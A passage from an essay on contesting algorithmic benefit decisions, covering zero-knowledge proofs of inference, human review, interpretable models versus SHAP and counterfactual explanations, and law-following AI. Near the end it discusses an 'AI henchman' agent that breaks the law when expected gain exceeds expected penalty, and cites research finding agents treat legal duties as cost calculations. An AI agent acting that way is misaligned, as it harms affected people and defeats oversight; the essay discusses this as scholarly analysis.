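3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematical evidence that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. The statement is that the contents of the three envelopes satisfy y = r(x).
4. Anyone can check the proof, and can check that the office used the same commitment A in every case.
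5. If the claimant sues, a court can order the office to open the envelopes and can confirm that nobody has changed what was inside.

Some decisions also involve chance, such as the lottery by which the US State Department gives out 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Programming errors produced incorrect results for the 2012 fiscal year, and some applicants suspect that officials favour people who have helped the United States. The software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could rerun the draw to check it. Kroll and colleagues propose using a fixed random seed, which people outside the department would help choose, and then proving that the committed software produced the announced winners. It would be harder to prove that nobody had added invented applicants to the draw.

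Such a proof would protect the claimant from some real abuses. An official who disliked her could not have raised her score by hand, and the office could not replace the model before a hearing and claim it had always used the new one. This would give her much of what Fuller meant by congruence, though in an odd form, because the office would have declared a rule she could not read.

The timing protects her less than it protects a visa applicant. The State Department can publish its commitment before anyone applies, but the benefits office already has its claimants' files. Someone there could train twenty models, pick one that selects a family they dislike, and only then publish a commitment to it.

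A valid proof would not show that the data were correct. If her file wrongly recorded two changes of address, the office could still prove that its rule turned this false record into a high score. As Kroll and colleagues say, a proof also would not show that the rule was lawful or sensible. The office could just as well prove that it had followed a rule selecting everyone born on a Tuesday.

They add that learned rules are harder to verify. An office can commit to a trained model as it can to any other file, but no designer wrote down what the rule was supposed to be, so there is no independent specification to compare the model with. Policymakers would have to state the properties they want, such as that changing a person's recorded sex never changes the decision, and engineers could then prove that the system has them. Choosing the right property is difficult. Pauline Kim replies in *Auditing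 Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that technical tools cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes by themselves, because the causes often lie in society rather than in the code. For example, a model that ignores sex may still give weight to part-time work, which more women than men do.

### How far the proofs scale

Producing a proof takes far more computing than producing the output. *zkComposer* (2026) measured the zkGPT system on a machine with 192 processor cores. Generating 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) took 94.55 milliseconds, and proving that they had been generated correctly took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long.

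Whether this matters depends on the model and on how soon anyone needs the proof. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that a tool called zkPyTorch can prove the output of an older image classifier in 2.2 seconds, and that of Llama-3 8B, a fairly small language model, in 150 seconds per token. If the benefits office's model were about as demanding as the image classifier, one machine could prove the scores of all 50,000 households in about 31 hours, which would be practical for a list that the office draws up once a year. If the office instead used the language model to write a 100-token assessment of each household, the machine would take about 24 years to prove them all.

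Checking a proof takes much less time than producing one, which helps claimants. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured another system, zkLLM, on a language model with seven billion parameters. The proof took 388.3 seconds to produce and 2.36 seconds to verify. The paper's own method takes only milliseconds for both steps, but it reveals some of the model's weights and relies on an assumption about how models behave, not on cryptography alone.

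Other researchers have tried to divide up the work or handle larger models. In *NanoZK*, Wang (2026) proves each layer of a language model separately so that many machines can work at once, but an auditor has to check every layer to be fully sure. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a method meant for models as large as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, without making the proof longer or slower to check, though such a proof can still be slow to produce.

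*Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered such proofs, and concluded that the technique needed more research and development before anyone could use it with the largest models. Even a fast proof would cover only the step from input data to output. *VeriLoRA* (2025) distinguishes this from proving that a developer trained a model as claimed, or that the model meets a standard of accuracy or fairness. A claimant who suspected that the office had left favourable cases out of the training data would need a proof of training.

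### Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

Since no proof can show that a decision was right, the claimant still depends on a person who can correct it. Nearly every version of contestability includes human review, but that review can be a formality. European data protection regulators, whom Hildebrandt cites, count a decision as fully automated if an official routinely applies a computer-generated profile without influencing the result.

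In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) compared 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. Worse, in his view, the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems and leaves front-line staff to take the blame when those systems fail.

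Officials can defer to a system almost completely. From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into groups that received different kinds of help. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. That figure does not show how many errors they missed, because nobody knows how often the system was wrong.

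Experiments with planted errors can measure how well people catch a system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from about 82 to about 46 per cent. A caseworker who has only a score and a file with little in it would probably find mistakes harder to catch than these radiologists did, since they were trained specialists and could see the scans themselves.

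People do not always defer, however. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused staff to see the wrong risk scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They could judge a call without the software because they had other information about the family, including what the caller had told them. The Kentucky and Virginia judges also came to follow their risk scores less over time, though departing from a score helps only if officials can tell good advice from bad.

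Most of this evidence concerns people who check outputs as they arrive. An appeal differs somewhat because the claimant supplies facts and arguments that were not in the model's input. She can produce the tenancy agreement showing that she moved once, and an official who reads it no longer has to guess whether the score is sound. This is probably the best reason to prefer a hearing to routine approval by a second official.

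But an appeal corrects only the cases that people bring. Suppose 25 of the 250 investigated households that owe nothing appeal, and reviewers correct half of those cases. About 12 households would get their money back early, and more than 230 would not. Doubling the reviewers' success rate would help about 12 more. Continuing everyone's payments until an official found grounds to stop them would help far more households, and would not depend on who had the time and confidence to complain.

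Green would require agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it, and to submit the evidence to public review. The benefits office could gather this evidence fairly cheaply. It could give its caseworkers a hundred old files with known mistakes in the scores, include a claimant's letter of objection in some of them, and count how many mistakes the caseworkers corrected with and without a letter.

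## Readable models or explanations added afterwards

An official who reopens the claimant's case has to compare her letter of objection with an explanation of why the model selected her. If the office used an interpretable model, it can give the official and the claimant the model itself. If it used a black-box model, it needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate program produces after the model has produced its result. Researchers disagree about whether post-hoc explanations are good enough for decisions that affect whether someone can pay their rent.

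In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues against relying on explanations added to black-box models afterwards. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who has worked on models for medicine, criminal justice, credit and the electricity grid, wants organisations to use interpretable models wherever mistakes would do serious harm. She argues that if an explanation matched the black box in every case, an organisation could use the explanation as its model and discard the black box. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong about some people, and nobody reading it can tell which.

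An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs while misdescribing how the model reached them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether police will arrest a person again after release. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, built a simple model that imitated COMPAS, found that the imitation depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so an imitation can use race even if the original uses only the other two. Rudin says it is entirely possible that COMPAS does not use race directly.

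### Learning a points table from data

The interpretable models that Rudin recommends include scoring systems, which are tables that give a few points for each of a handful of facts. People have made them by hand since at least 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess made one to predict who would violate parole. It gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". The main argument for readable models is that anyone who can read them can see flaws like these.

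A program can now learn such a table. One that Rudin reproduces predicts arrest within three years of release. Prior arrests add at most two points, an arrest for breaking a local ordinance adds one, and being 18 to 24 at release adds one. Being 40 or over subtracts one. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9 per cent, 1 means 50 per cent and 2 means 73.1 per cent. If a man's file says he was released at 22 with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, he gets one point for his age and one for the arrests. If he was actually 32, he can see that the mistake raised his estimated risk from 50 to 73.1 per cent.

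The program looks for the table that makes this sum as small as possible:

average loss + λ × (number of features that carry points)

The loss is the one that logistic regression uses, and λ is the penalty for each extra feature. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a feature only when doing so lowers the average loss by at least 0.01. Points must also be whole numbers from −10 to 10, which makes the search much harder than ordinary training. Ten features allow 21¹⁰ tables, about 17 trillion. Rounding the weights of a logistic regression would be quicker, but Rudin says it tends to give inaccurate tables. She reports that newer algorithms can find the best table or nearly the best within a few minutes if the number of features is moderate.

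A related program, CORELS, learns short lists of if-then rules. On data from Broward County, Florida, it produced a list that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73). A defendant who cannot see the formula cannot tell which mistakes matter.

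This comparison is good evidence against paying for a secret formula, but weak evidence against using a black-box model with ten million learned weights. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could interpret it if its owner published it. The Florida list also predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man who comes before the court, whatever his record. He can read the rule but cannot do anything to change its prediction, so he can reasonably complain that it is unfair.

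Rudin describes another kind of model that might suit the benefits office better. It selects anyone who meets at least one of a list of alternatives, such as "three late reports and a mismatch with the tax record, or two unexplained deposits above the savings limit". The whole list might run to several pages, but the office would need to show the claimant only the alternative that applied to her. That reason would be complete, because the rule would have selected her whatever else was in her file.

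### Why a simple model might be among the good ones

Rudin uses model multiplicity to explain how a model simple enough for a claimant to read could also predict well. If the set of nearly equally good models is large and varied enough, it probably includes some that a simpler formula could approximate closely. The set may then include that simpler formula too, although the office would still have to find it.

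Rudin presents this as a theory that would explain her experience, and she appropriately qualifies it with "probably" and "I suspect." A collection of a million good models could consist entirely of complicated ones. Very different algorithms often do about equally well on the same data, which she takes as a sign that the collection is large. That observation is most useful to an office that has tried only complicated models and found that several do about equally well. An office that finds logistic regression does as well as the others already has a readable model and doesn't need the theory.

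Readable models can also disagree with one another. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) discusses generalised additive models, which give each feature its own curve and add up the results:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Some additive models also include terms for pairs of features. A person can see from each curve how the score changes with, for instance, the number of address changes. But additive models with similar accuracy can have different curves. In one, risk might rise steadily with each move, and in another it might stay flat until the third. The claimant, who moved twice, would get a different explanation of her case from each model.

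Rudin sees this as an advantage, because experts can choose the version that makes the most sense to them without losing accuracy. That seems right if the office chooses openly and before it scores anyone. An office that chose in private might pick the curves that were easiest to defend to the public, whether or not they reflected anything true about overpayments.

### How much accuracy a readable model costs

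Many engineers assume that a more readable model must be less accurate. Rudin traces some of this belief to a chart in a 2016 research announcement by DARPA, the American military research agency. The chart shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain, but its axes had no units and it was not based on any data.

She gives two examples against it from her own work. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the records included free-text repair notes and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The researchers gained more by reading their models, noticing mistakes in the data and correcting them. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict defaults and explain it afterwards. Rudin and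 her colleagues instead entered an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and won a prize. She reports no difference in performance between the interpretable and the black-box models.

Later comparisons are more mixed. *XNNTab* (2025) tested several methods on seven datasets and measured macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds the cases in each category without wrongly including others. Logistic regression came within 0.04 of XGBoost, a popular method that adds up many small decision trees, on three of the datasets. On the other four it was between 0.15 and 0.62 behind. On the dataset with the largest gap, logistic regression scored 0.36 and XGBoost 0.97, but a single decision tree, a flow chart of simple questions, scored 0.93. An office that tried only one readable method could therefore wrongly conclude that readable models do not work on its data.

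On six of the seven datasets, the paper's own method, a neural network that it classes as fully interpretable, either beat XGBoost or came within about 0.02 of it. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that an additive version of a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, performed comparably to its black-box counterpart. Both papers promote a new method, and Rudin warns that researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. She was writing about complicated models, but the warning applies equally to readable ones.

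Comparisons with neural networks can also mislead, because a readable model could match a neural network on tabular data and still perform worse than another black box, such as XGBoost. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models remain competitive with neural networks, especially on small datasets, but that methods like XGBoost generally outperform neural networks on tabular data.

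In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison, training about 25 million models on 51 datasets hand-picked from 1,053. The best results usually came from combining many tuned versions of a model. Neural networks combined this way equalled or beat methods like XGBoost, and on small datasets foundation models, which are trained beforehand on many other tables, did best. All of these are too complex for the claimant's lawyer to work through with a calculator.

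The competition does not show how much the office would lose by using a simpler model. Its main leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which come from chess, and a lead of 400 points means that one model should beat another about ten times out of eleven. Elo ratings count wins but not their size, so a model that was better by a tenth of a per cent on every dataset would get a far higher rating, though no claimant would notice the difference.

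Less is known about how readable models compare with one another. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. On tasks that sort cases into two groups, as the benefits office does, they found no stable ranking, and no dataset property they measured reliably predicted which method would do best. Methods designed to produce very short models took much longer to train. They tested no black boxes, but report that Kruschel and colleagues, who compared additive models, found strong evidence against the supposed trade-off.

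The benefits office has 4,000 past cases and a few dozen columns with clear meanings, such as late reports and months on benefit. Rudin's claim is most plausible for this kind of problem. If a black box found 250 overpayments among 500 investigated households and a readable model found 240, the readable model would put ten more households that owed nothing through the burden of an investigation. In return, all 260 households investigated in error could check the calculation. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model and accepting a complicated one only if the gain is "both significant and relevant", which the paper describes as a judgment call. Avoiding ten mistaken investigations would probably not justify a black box, but avoiding a hundred might.

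### Images and language

Rudin's claim depends on features that are meaningful before training begins. A computer receives a photograph as millions of numbers for brightness and colour, and no short list of pixels distinguishes one bird from another. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in accuracy on images.

Rudin's group built a neural network with an extra layer of prototypes, which are small parts of the training images. To classify a photograph of a sparrow, the network compares the bird's head, throat and feathers with prototypes from each species, gives each comparison a similarity score, and adds up the scores. A person can see which pairs of image parts produced the result. Rudin says these networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they are based on.

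Prototypes are more informative than saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a network relied on. Rudin shows two such maps for a photograph of a husky, one explaining why it might be a husky and the other why it might be a flute, and they look almost the same. A prototype at least gives the viewer something to compare the highlighted part with. But the layers below the prototypes, which determine how similar two throats are, remain as hard to follow as before, so the viewer may not be able to tell whether the network matched their colour or their shape.

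Readable models are even harder to use with text. If the office used a language model to assess claimants' letters, no points table could do the same job, and asking the model for its reasons would create other problems. The office could use the language model only to find particular facts, such as the date on which a claimant reported a new job, and then score those facts with a readable table. The claimant could then check each fact against her letter and dispute any errors. But the office would lose whatever else the language model might have found in the letter, which may be most of the reason for using one.

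Researchers are also trying to make the newer foundation models for tables easier to read. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) discusses predictions that depend explicitly on past examples, and compares this to how doctors and lawyers check a decision against earlier cases. A lawyer could challenge such a prediction by arguing that the past examples differ from the client's case, as lawyers often do with precedents. But here the examples would be other households' benefit files, which the office could not simply hand over.

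### The nearest change that alters the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) made the best-known proposal for explaining a black-box model's decisions without showing how the model works, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They would tell a refused borrower, for example, that her income was £30,000 and that she would have got the loan if it had been £45,000. They think explanations should help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better result next time, and that a statement like this helps with all three without requiring the lender to reveal its formula.

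To find such a statement, a computer searches for an altered file x′ that is as close as possible to the real file x and gets the desired output y′. It keeps the model f fixed and minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises an altered file for missing the target output, and the second penalises it for differing from the real file. The computer raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring the distance d by adding up the changes in all the features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies between people. This favours explanations that change only one or two facts.

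A very small model shows how the method works. The office flags a claimant if s is at least 0, where

s = −2 + 0.8a + 0.5b + 0.03c

Here a is the number of times the claimant changed address in the past year, b is the number of her late reports and c is the number of months she has been out of work. She has moved twice, made one late report and been out of work for ten months, so her score is −2 + 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.4, and the office flags her.

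With one fewer address change she would have scored −0.4, and with one fewer late report −0.1. Either score would have kept her off the list, so the office could truthfully give her either explanation. But she should change only the late reporting, because she had a duty to report on time, whereas she was free to move house and may have had to. If the office tells her only about the address changes, it gives her a reason to stay in an unsuitable flat and no reason to report on time.

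Rudin's argument that explanations must sometimes be wrong applies to simplified copies of a whole model, not to counterfactuals. A counterfactual describes one thing the model would do, and the office can check it by running the model again. However, many counterfactuals may be true at once. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) used a German credit dataset with 20 features and a common type of black-box model, and found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person.

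Wachter and colleagues consider the variety of counterfactuals helpful and recommend giving people several. They also warn against reading too much into what a counterfactual leaves out. If the nearest change that would alter the decision includes a person's race, the model treated that person differently because of race, but race may still have affected the decision even when that change doesn't include it.

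### Dividing the score among the facts

Another popular method gives each feature a share of the credit for the score. It uses Shapley values, which economists developed to divide the gains from cooperation. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain them with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To decide what one employee contributed, take every possible group of the others, see how much profit rises when she joins, and average the results. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the idea to models under the name SHAP. The attribution to feature i is

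φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out feature i. The term v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i, so the formula averages what feature i adds over every order in which the features could be revealed. Forty features have 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion, so programs usually rely on approximations or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

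Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only way of dividing the credit that has three properties. The attributions and the average output add up to the actual output. A missing feature gets no credit. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its attribution does not fall.

For a model that only adds up weighted features, the calculation is easy if the features are independent. Each attribution is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average. The office must still choose which group of people to average over. It could compare the claimant with all claimants, or only with those in short-term lets, who move much more often.

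| | Claimant | Average, all claimants | Attribution | Average, short-term lets | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address changes | 2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2 | 0 |
| Late reports | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Months without work | 10 | 5 | 0.15 | 5 | 0.15 |
| Average score | | | −1.25 | | −0.05 |

In each column, the average score plus the attributions equals 0.4, as it should. When she is compared with all claimants, her address changes are by far the main reason for her score. When she is compared with people in short-term lets, they contribute nothing and the late report becomes the main reason. Both answers are correct, because the first describes how she differs from claimants in general and the second how she differs from people who rent as she does. But a letter that gives "main reason: address changes" without naming the comparison group is hardly more informative than the score.

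The disagreement arises, even though nothing about this model is hidden, because the question asks for one main reason when several facts together produced the result. The advantage of the readable formula is that the claimant's lawyer can calculate both columns instead of having to accept the office's choice between them.

Chen and colleagues give an even stranger example. Their model uses height, weight and sex, and they compare a man with a baseline in which every feature is 0. His sex gets an attribution of 0 if the data record men as 0 and women as 1, but −10 in the equivalent model with the codes swapped. Whether the man learns that his sex lowered his score therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of code.

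Versions of the method also differ in how they treat correlated features. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019), Sundararajan and Najmi found that some versions give credit to features the model never uses. Such a version might attribute part of a score to ethnicity when the model used only postcode. Someone investigating discrimination might want to know about that link, but the attribution does not reflect how the model calculated the score. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that having so many versions makes the proof of uniqueness meaningless.

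Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, add that the most important feature can change depending on whether the method explains the probability, the log-odds (the total that the formula converts into a probability) or the yes-or-no decision. The claimant presumably cares about the decision, but a data team may find it more natural to explain the total.

### When the office chooses the explanation

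Bordt and colleagues think this freedom is harmless in some settings. They call a setting cooperative if everyone involved wants the explanation to be as informative as possible, as when engineers look for faults in their own model. Rudin accepts something similar. She describes a chest X-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable", which appears on images from a certain kind of machine and has nothing to do with the patient's lungs. She says even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed the problem.

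A setting is adversarial if the person giving the explanation would rather nobody used it. A bank that has refused a loan does not want to help the applicant sue. A benefits office has a duty to decide correctly that a bank does not have in the same way, but its officials will usually defend their decision once a claimant appeals.

Bordt and colleagues argue that an organisation in this position can choose a convenient explanation without saying anything false. It can choose the explanation method and its settings, the comparison group and the model itself. When they applied four methods to the same prediction about the same person, SHAP gave a large share of the importance to the first of 12 features, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the largest share to the ninth. On a diabetes dataset, two models made the same prediction in 94 per cent of cases, but their SHAP explanations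 could differ considerably even when their predictions matched.

A model's owner can also manipulate the explanations outright. Many explanation methods mix a person's data with other people's, which creates files that could not belong to anyone, such as that of a 19-year-old with 30 years on benefit. The owner can alter the explanations by changing how the model treats these files, without changing any decision about a real person. Other researchers had already shown that this works. Bordt and colleagues say an auditor with access to the code could in principle detect such a trick, but would struggle to object to an ordinary choice between two reasonable methods.

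They therefore advise an outside examiner to ignore the explanations and test the model directly. An examiner who can submit invented files and see the results can find out whether changing a claimant's sex or nationality changes the decision. She needs that access anyway to check whether the explanations are true. This is good advice for a regulator, but a claimant with no expert still needs somebody to tell her what in her file counted against her.

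Their evidence shows that organisations could mislead people, but not how often they do. A regulator could make this harder by fixing the method and the comparison group for every office in advance. Bordt and colleagues would answer that no choice is uniquely correct, but the same is true of a voting age. A fixed comparison group would at least stop an office from picking a new one for each appeal, though the office could still choose its model with the explanations in mind.

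Bordt and colleagues expect the interpretable models Rudin recommends to be harder to manipulate, but when they wrote, they knew of no research on how such models fare in an adversarial setting. An office could choose the points in a scoring table to suit itself and still publish a table that looks fair.

### Advice that nobody can follow

People who design explanations often hope to give recourse, meaning a change that the person can make to get a different decision, but a true counterfactual may not offer any. Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from their earlier grades, entrance test score and race. For one student, it found that she would have had an average predicted score if her test result had been 33.5 and she had been white. Earlier attempts had produced race values of 0.3 and −0.4 because the search treated race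 as a continuous quantity.

The statement about race was useless as advice, but it was valuable because it showed that the network's predictions depended on race. A program that removed unchangeable facts from its explanations would give better advice but hide this dependence. An office that wants its explanations to serve both purposes would have to provide two lists, one of facts that affected the decision and one of things the claimant could do.

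The benefits example has a similar problem, because the method treats each fact as if it could change alone, though one change often brings another. If the claimant found work and her months without work fell to 0, she would score 0.1, and the office would still flag her. If she had to move for the job, her score would rise to 0.9. Wachter and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that people may use counterfactuals to find errors in their data, and that accurate models of cause and effect are difficult to build and explain.

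Even when changes are possible, some are harder than others. Rudin points out that one applicant may find it easier to save money and another to get a better-paid job, and that the lender cannot know which is easier without asking. The applicant may also find out only later that the change is harder than she expected.

Advice can also become outdated when the model changes. Bordt and colleagues used one model to generate counterfactuals for a typical person in the German credit data, then tried them on another model that had made the same decision. Fewer than half of them worked on the second model. An office that retrains its model every quarter could give a claimant correct advice in January and flag her in April even though her file follows it. The office could honour the January advice for a fixed period, but it would then miss some overpayments that the new model would have found.

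A readable table lets a person work out all the combinations of changes for themselves, but it cannot create options that the features do not allow.

### Whether explanations help people find mistakes

Much of the research on explanations does not measure whether people find errors. Lundberg and Lee reported that, in user studies, SHAP values agreed with human intuition better than earlier methods did. Participants in a study by Yurrita and colleagues felt better informed when a loan decision came with an explanation. Neither finding shows that anyone could tell a correct decision from an incorrect one. An explanation that people find natural may even make them less likely to check it.

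Experiments that test whether people spot a model's errors are discouraging for both readable models and explanations added afterwards. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. People who could see a simple model with few features were better at predicting what it would do. But people who could see inside a model were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept a computer's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

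Unlike these participants, a claimant has a stake in the decision and private knowledge of the case. She knows how often she moved, so if a table gives points for address changes, she can check whether the office has the right number. That is much easier than judging whether a price is plausible, and the experiments do not rule out that readable models would help with it. The office could test this by planting an error in a sample file, giving some claimants the table and others a SHAP explanation, and counting how many in each group find the error.

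An explanation may also look convincing when the model has learned nothing useful. Bordt and colleagues trained a model to identify breast cancer with 96 per cent accuracy, then retrained it on the same patients with randomly assigned diagnoses. The SHAP explanations for the two versions were hard to tell apart. A claimant could not tell from such an explanation that the model was worthless, and would need a test of its accuracy to find out.

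Readable models can mislead people in other ways. Wachter and colleagues cite a study by Nina Grgić-Hlača and others in which relying mainly on features that people considered fair made the algorithms slightly more racially biased and less accurate. People apparently aren't very good at guessing from a list of features how a model will treat different groups. An office that uses a readable table would still have to measure the table's effects.

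### Making the office justify a black box

Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version of her rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. She admits that the ban could drive companies out of some useful work if governments applied it too broadly, because a company that sells predictions one at a time loses its business when customers can read the formula. A government could pay once to develop a readable model and publish it.

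The weaker rule seems worth adopting for public bodies even if Rudin is wrong about accuracy. It would take the benefits office some staff time, and the public would learn whether the black box found ten more overpayments or a hundred. The results of Billa and colleagues suggest that the rule should require the office to try several readable methods. A single poor result from logistic regression should not be enough, because nobody can predict which method will do best on a new set of cases.

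Offices will reply that claimants would exploit a published table. Rudin answers that when a score is well designed, people's attempts to lower it improve matters. In the worked example, this is true of late reports but not of address changes. A claimant who learns that late reports count against her may start reporting on time, which is what the office wants. If she learns that moving house counts against her, she may stay where she is, and the office will recover no more money. Before publishing the table, the office would have to decide whether it was willing to defend that effect, and it might well remove address changes.

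## The view that AI systems should be trained to follow the law

Some lawyers and computer scientists want developers to train AI agents to refuse illegal orders. Suppose the benefits office uses an agent, a system built on a language model that can read files, write letters and stop payments, to act on the points table's ranking of households. If a manager ordered the agent to stop payments that the regulations require, they would want it to refuse.

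### Writing the law in code

The older approach was to translate the law into a form that a computer could apply mechanically. Take a self-driving van that learns in a simulator, where it earns a reward for each parcel it delivers and loses some for each second on the road. Nothing in this reward mentions traffic law, so the engineers have to add it. They might subtract a penalty λ for each violation:

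total = reward − λ × (number of violations)

The van learns to stop at a red light only when the penalty for running it outweighs the time saved. If running the light saves 40 seconds and the penalty is equivalent to a 30-second delay, the van learns to run it. With a 60-second penalty, it will stop at that light but still run one that would hold it up for 90 seconds.

Engineers can avoid this by writing the rule in logic and having a separate program block any move that would break it:

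red light AND NOT (police officer waving traffic through) → do not enter the junction

The van now cannot break the rule, however late it is, as long as its cameras read the light correctly. But someone had to think of the police officer, and someone will also have to think of roadworks and lights stuck on red. A duty to drive with reasonable care is much harder to write this way, because no list of conditions fully specifies what care requires.

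O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI*, describe much of the earlier scholarship as imagining a small, fixed set of formal rules that programmers code in advance. They cite Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who point out that if a court orders a robot not to consider race, someone must translate the order into code. One programmer might delete only the column that records race, while another might also delete postcodes. Both are interpreting the order, probably without a judge ever seeing how. Programmers must also redo this work whenever the law changes, which helps explain why the approach stayed narrow.

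Writing legal rules as code still suits rules with measurable conditions, such as speed limits and savings limits, where it can offer a guarantee that training cannot. Newer hybrid systems use a language model to find the facts in a document and a logical program to apply the rule to them. The claimant would still have trouble arguing that some of the money in her account was her sister's. Hildebrandt identifies this difficulty in "legal by design".

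### Agents that refuse illegal orders

O'Keefe and his co-authors Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter think language models have made most of this translation unnecessary. Current systems can read statutes as written, look up cases and reason about them with some reliability. They therefore think the law should impose duties directly on AI agents, and require developers to design agents that obey those duties even when the people they work for want otherwise.

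They contrast two kinds of loyal agent. A law-following AI serves its principal, the person or body that instructs it, but only within the law. An "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever this would help its principal and it expects to get away with it. A henchman would still obey many laws, because its principal may have to pay for violations. Roughly, it breaks a law when

gain > chance of being caught × cost of being caught

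If a violation brings in £10,000 and has a 5 per cent chance of being caught and costing £100,000, the expected cost is only £5,000, so the henchman goes ahead. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) reports that telling an agent the penalty can lead it to treat a legal duty as a calculation that favours breaking it.

The expected penalty for breaking the law may be close to nothing in government, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from being held to account afterwards. This is one reason O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for law-following AI is strongest there. Another is that rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders. A minister who wanted to cut off payments to everyone who had attended a protest would need caseworkers to do it, and some of them might refuse or tell a newspaper. Officials have carried out plenty of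 illegal orders, so this check was never reliable, but a staff of AI agents that obeyed illegal orders would remove it entirely. The argument is persuasive partly because it requires only that agents be no more obedient than officials, not that they understand the law better.

The proposal would make AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, points to Spanish investment funds and British authorised unit trusts as precedents. These are not legal persons, but they have their own tax identity and assets, and can face claims and sanctions. Courts could similarly collect a fine from money set aside to run an agent, and a regulator could withdraw the agent's permission to operate. Fines would probably do little to restrain an agent run by the state, since the state would be paying itself.

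O'Keefe and colleagues rely more on checks before use. In high-stakes settings, anyone deploying an agent would first have to show that it followed the law. They do not insist on perfect obedience to every law and are open to letting agents take some legal risks. They are also unsure which laws to include, though they consider the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law much more important than specialised areas. This priority is understandable, but the claimant depends mostly on specialised rules about savings, notice periods and payment dates. An agent that obeyed the central laws might still stop her rent money a week too early.

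### Law as content, method and blueprint

Law-following AI is part of a wider field that *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) calls legal alignment and divides into three pathways.

The first approach uses the content of the law as a standard for what a system may do. For example, an agent building a website would check the licences of the pictures it used and would not copy protected work without permission. Developers can adopt this standard without waiting for a legislature to impose duties on AI agents, by asking what the law would require of a person doing the same work.

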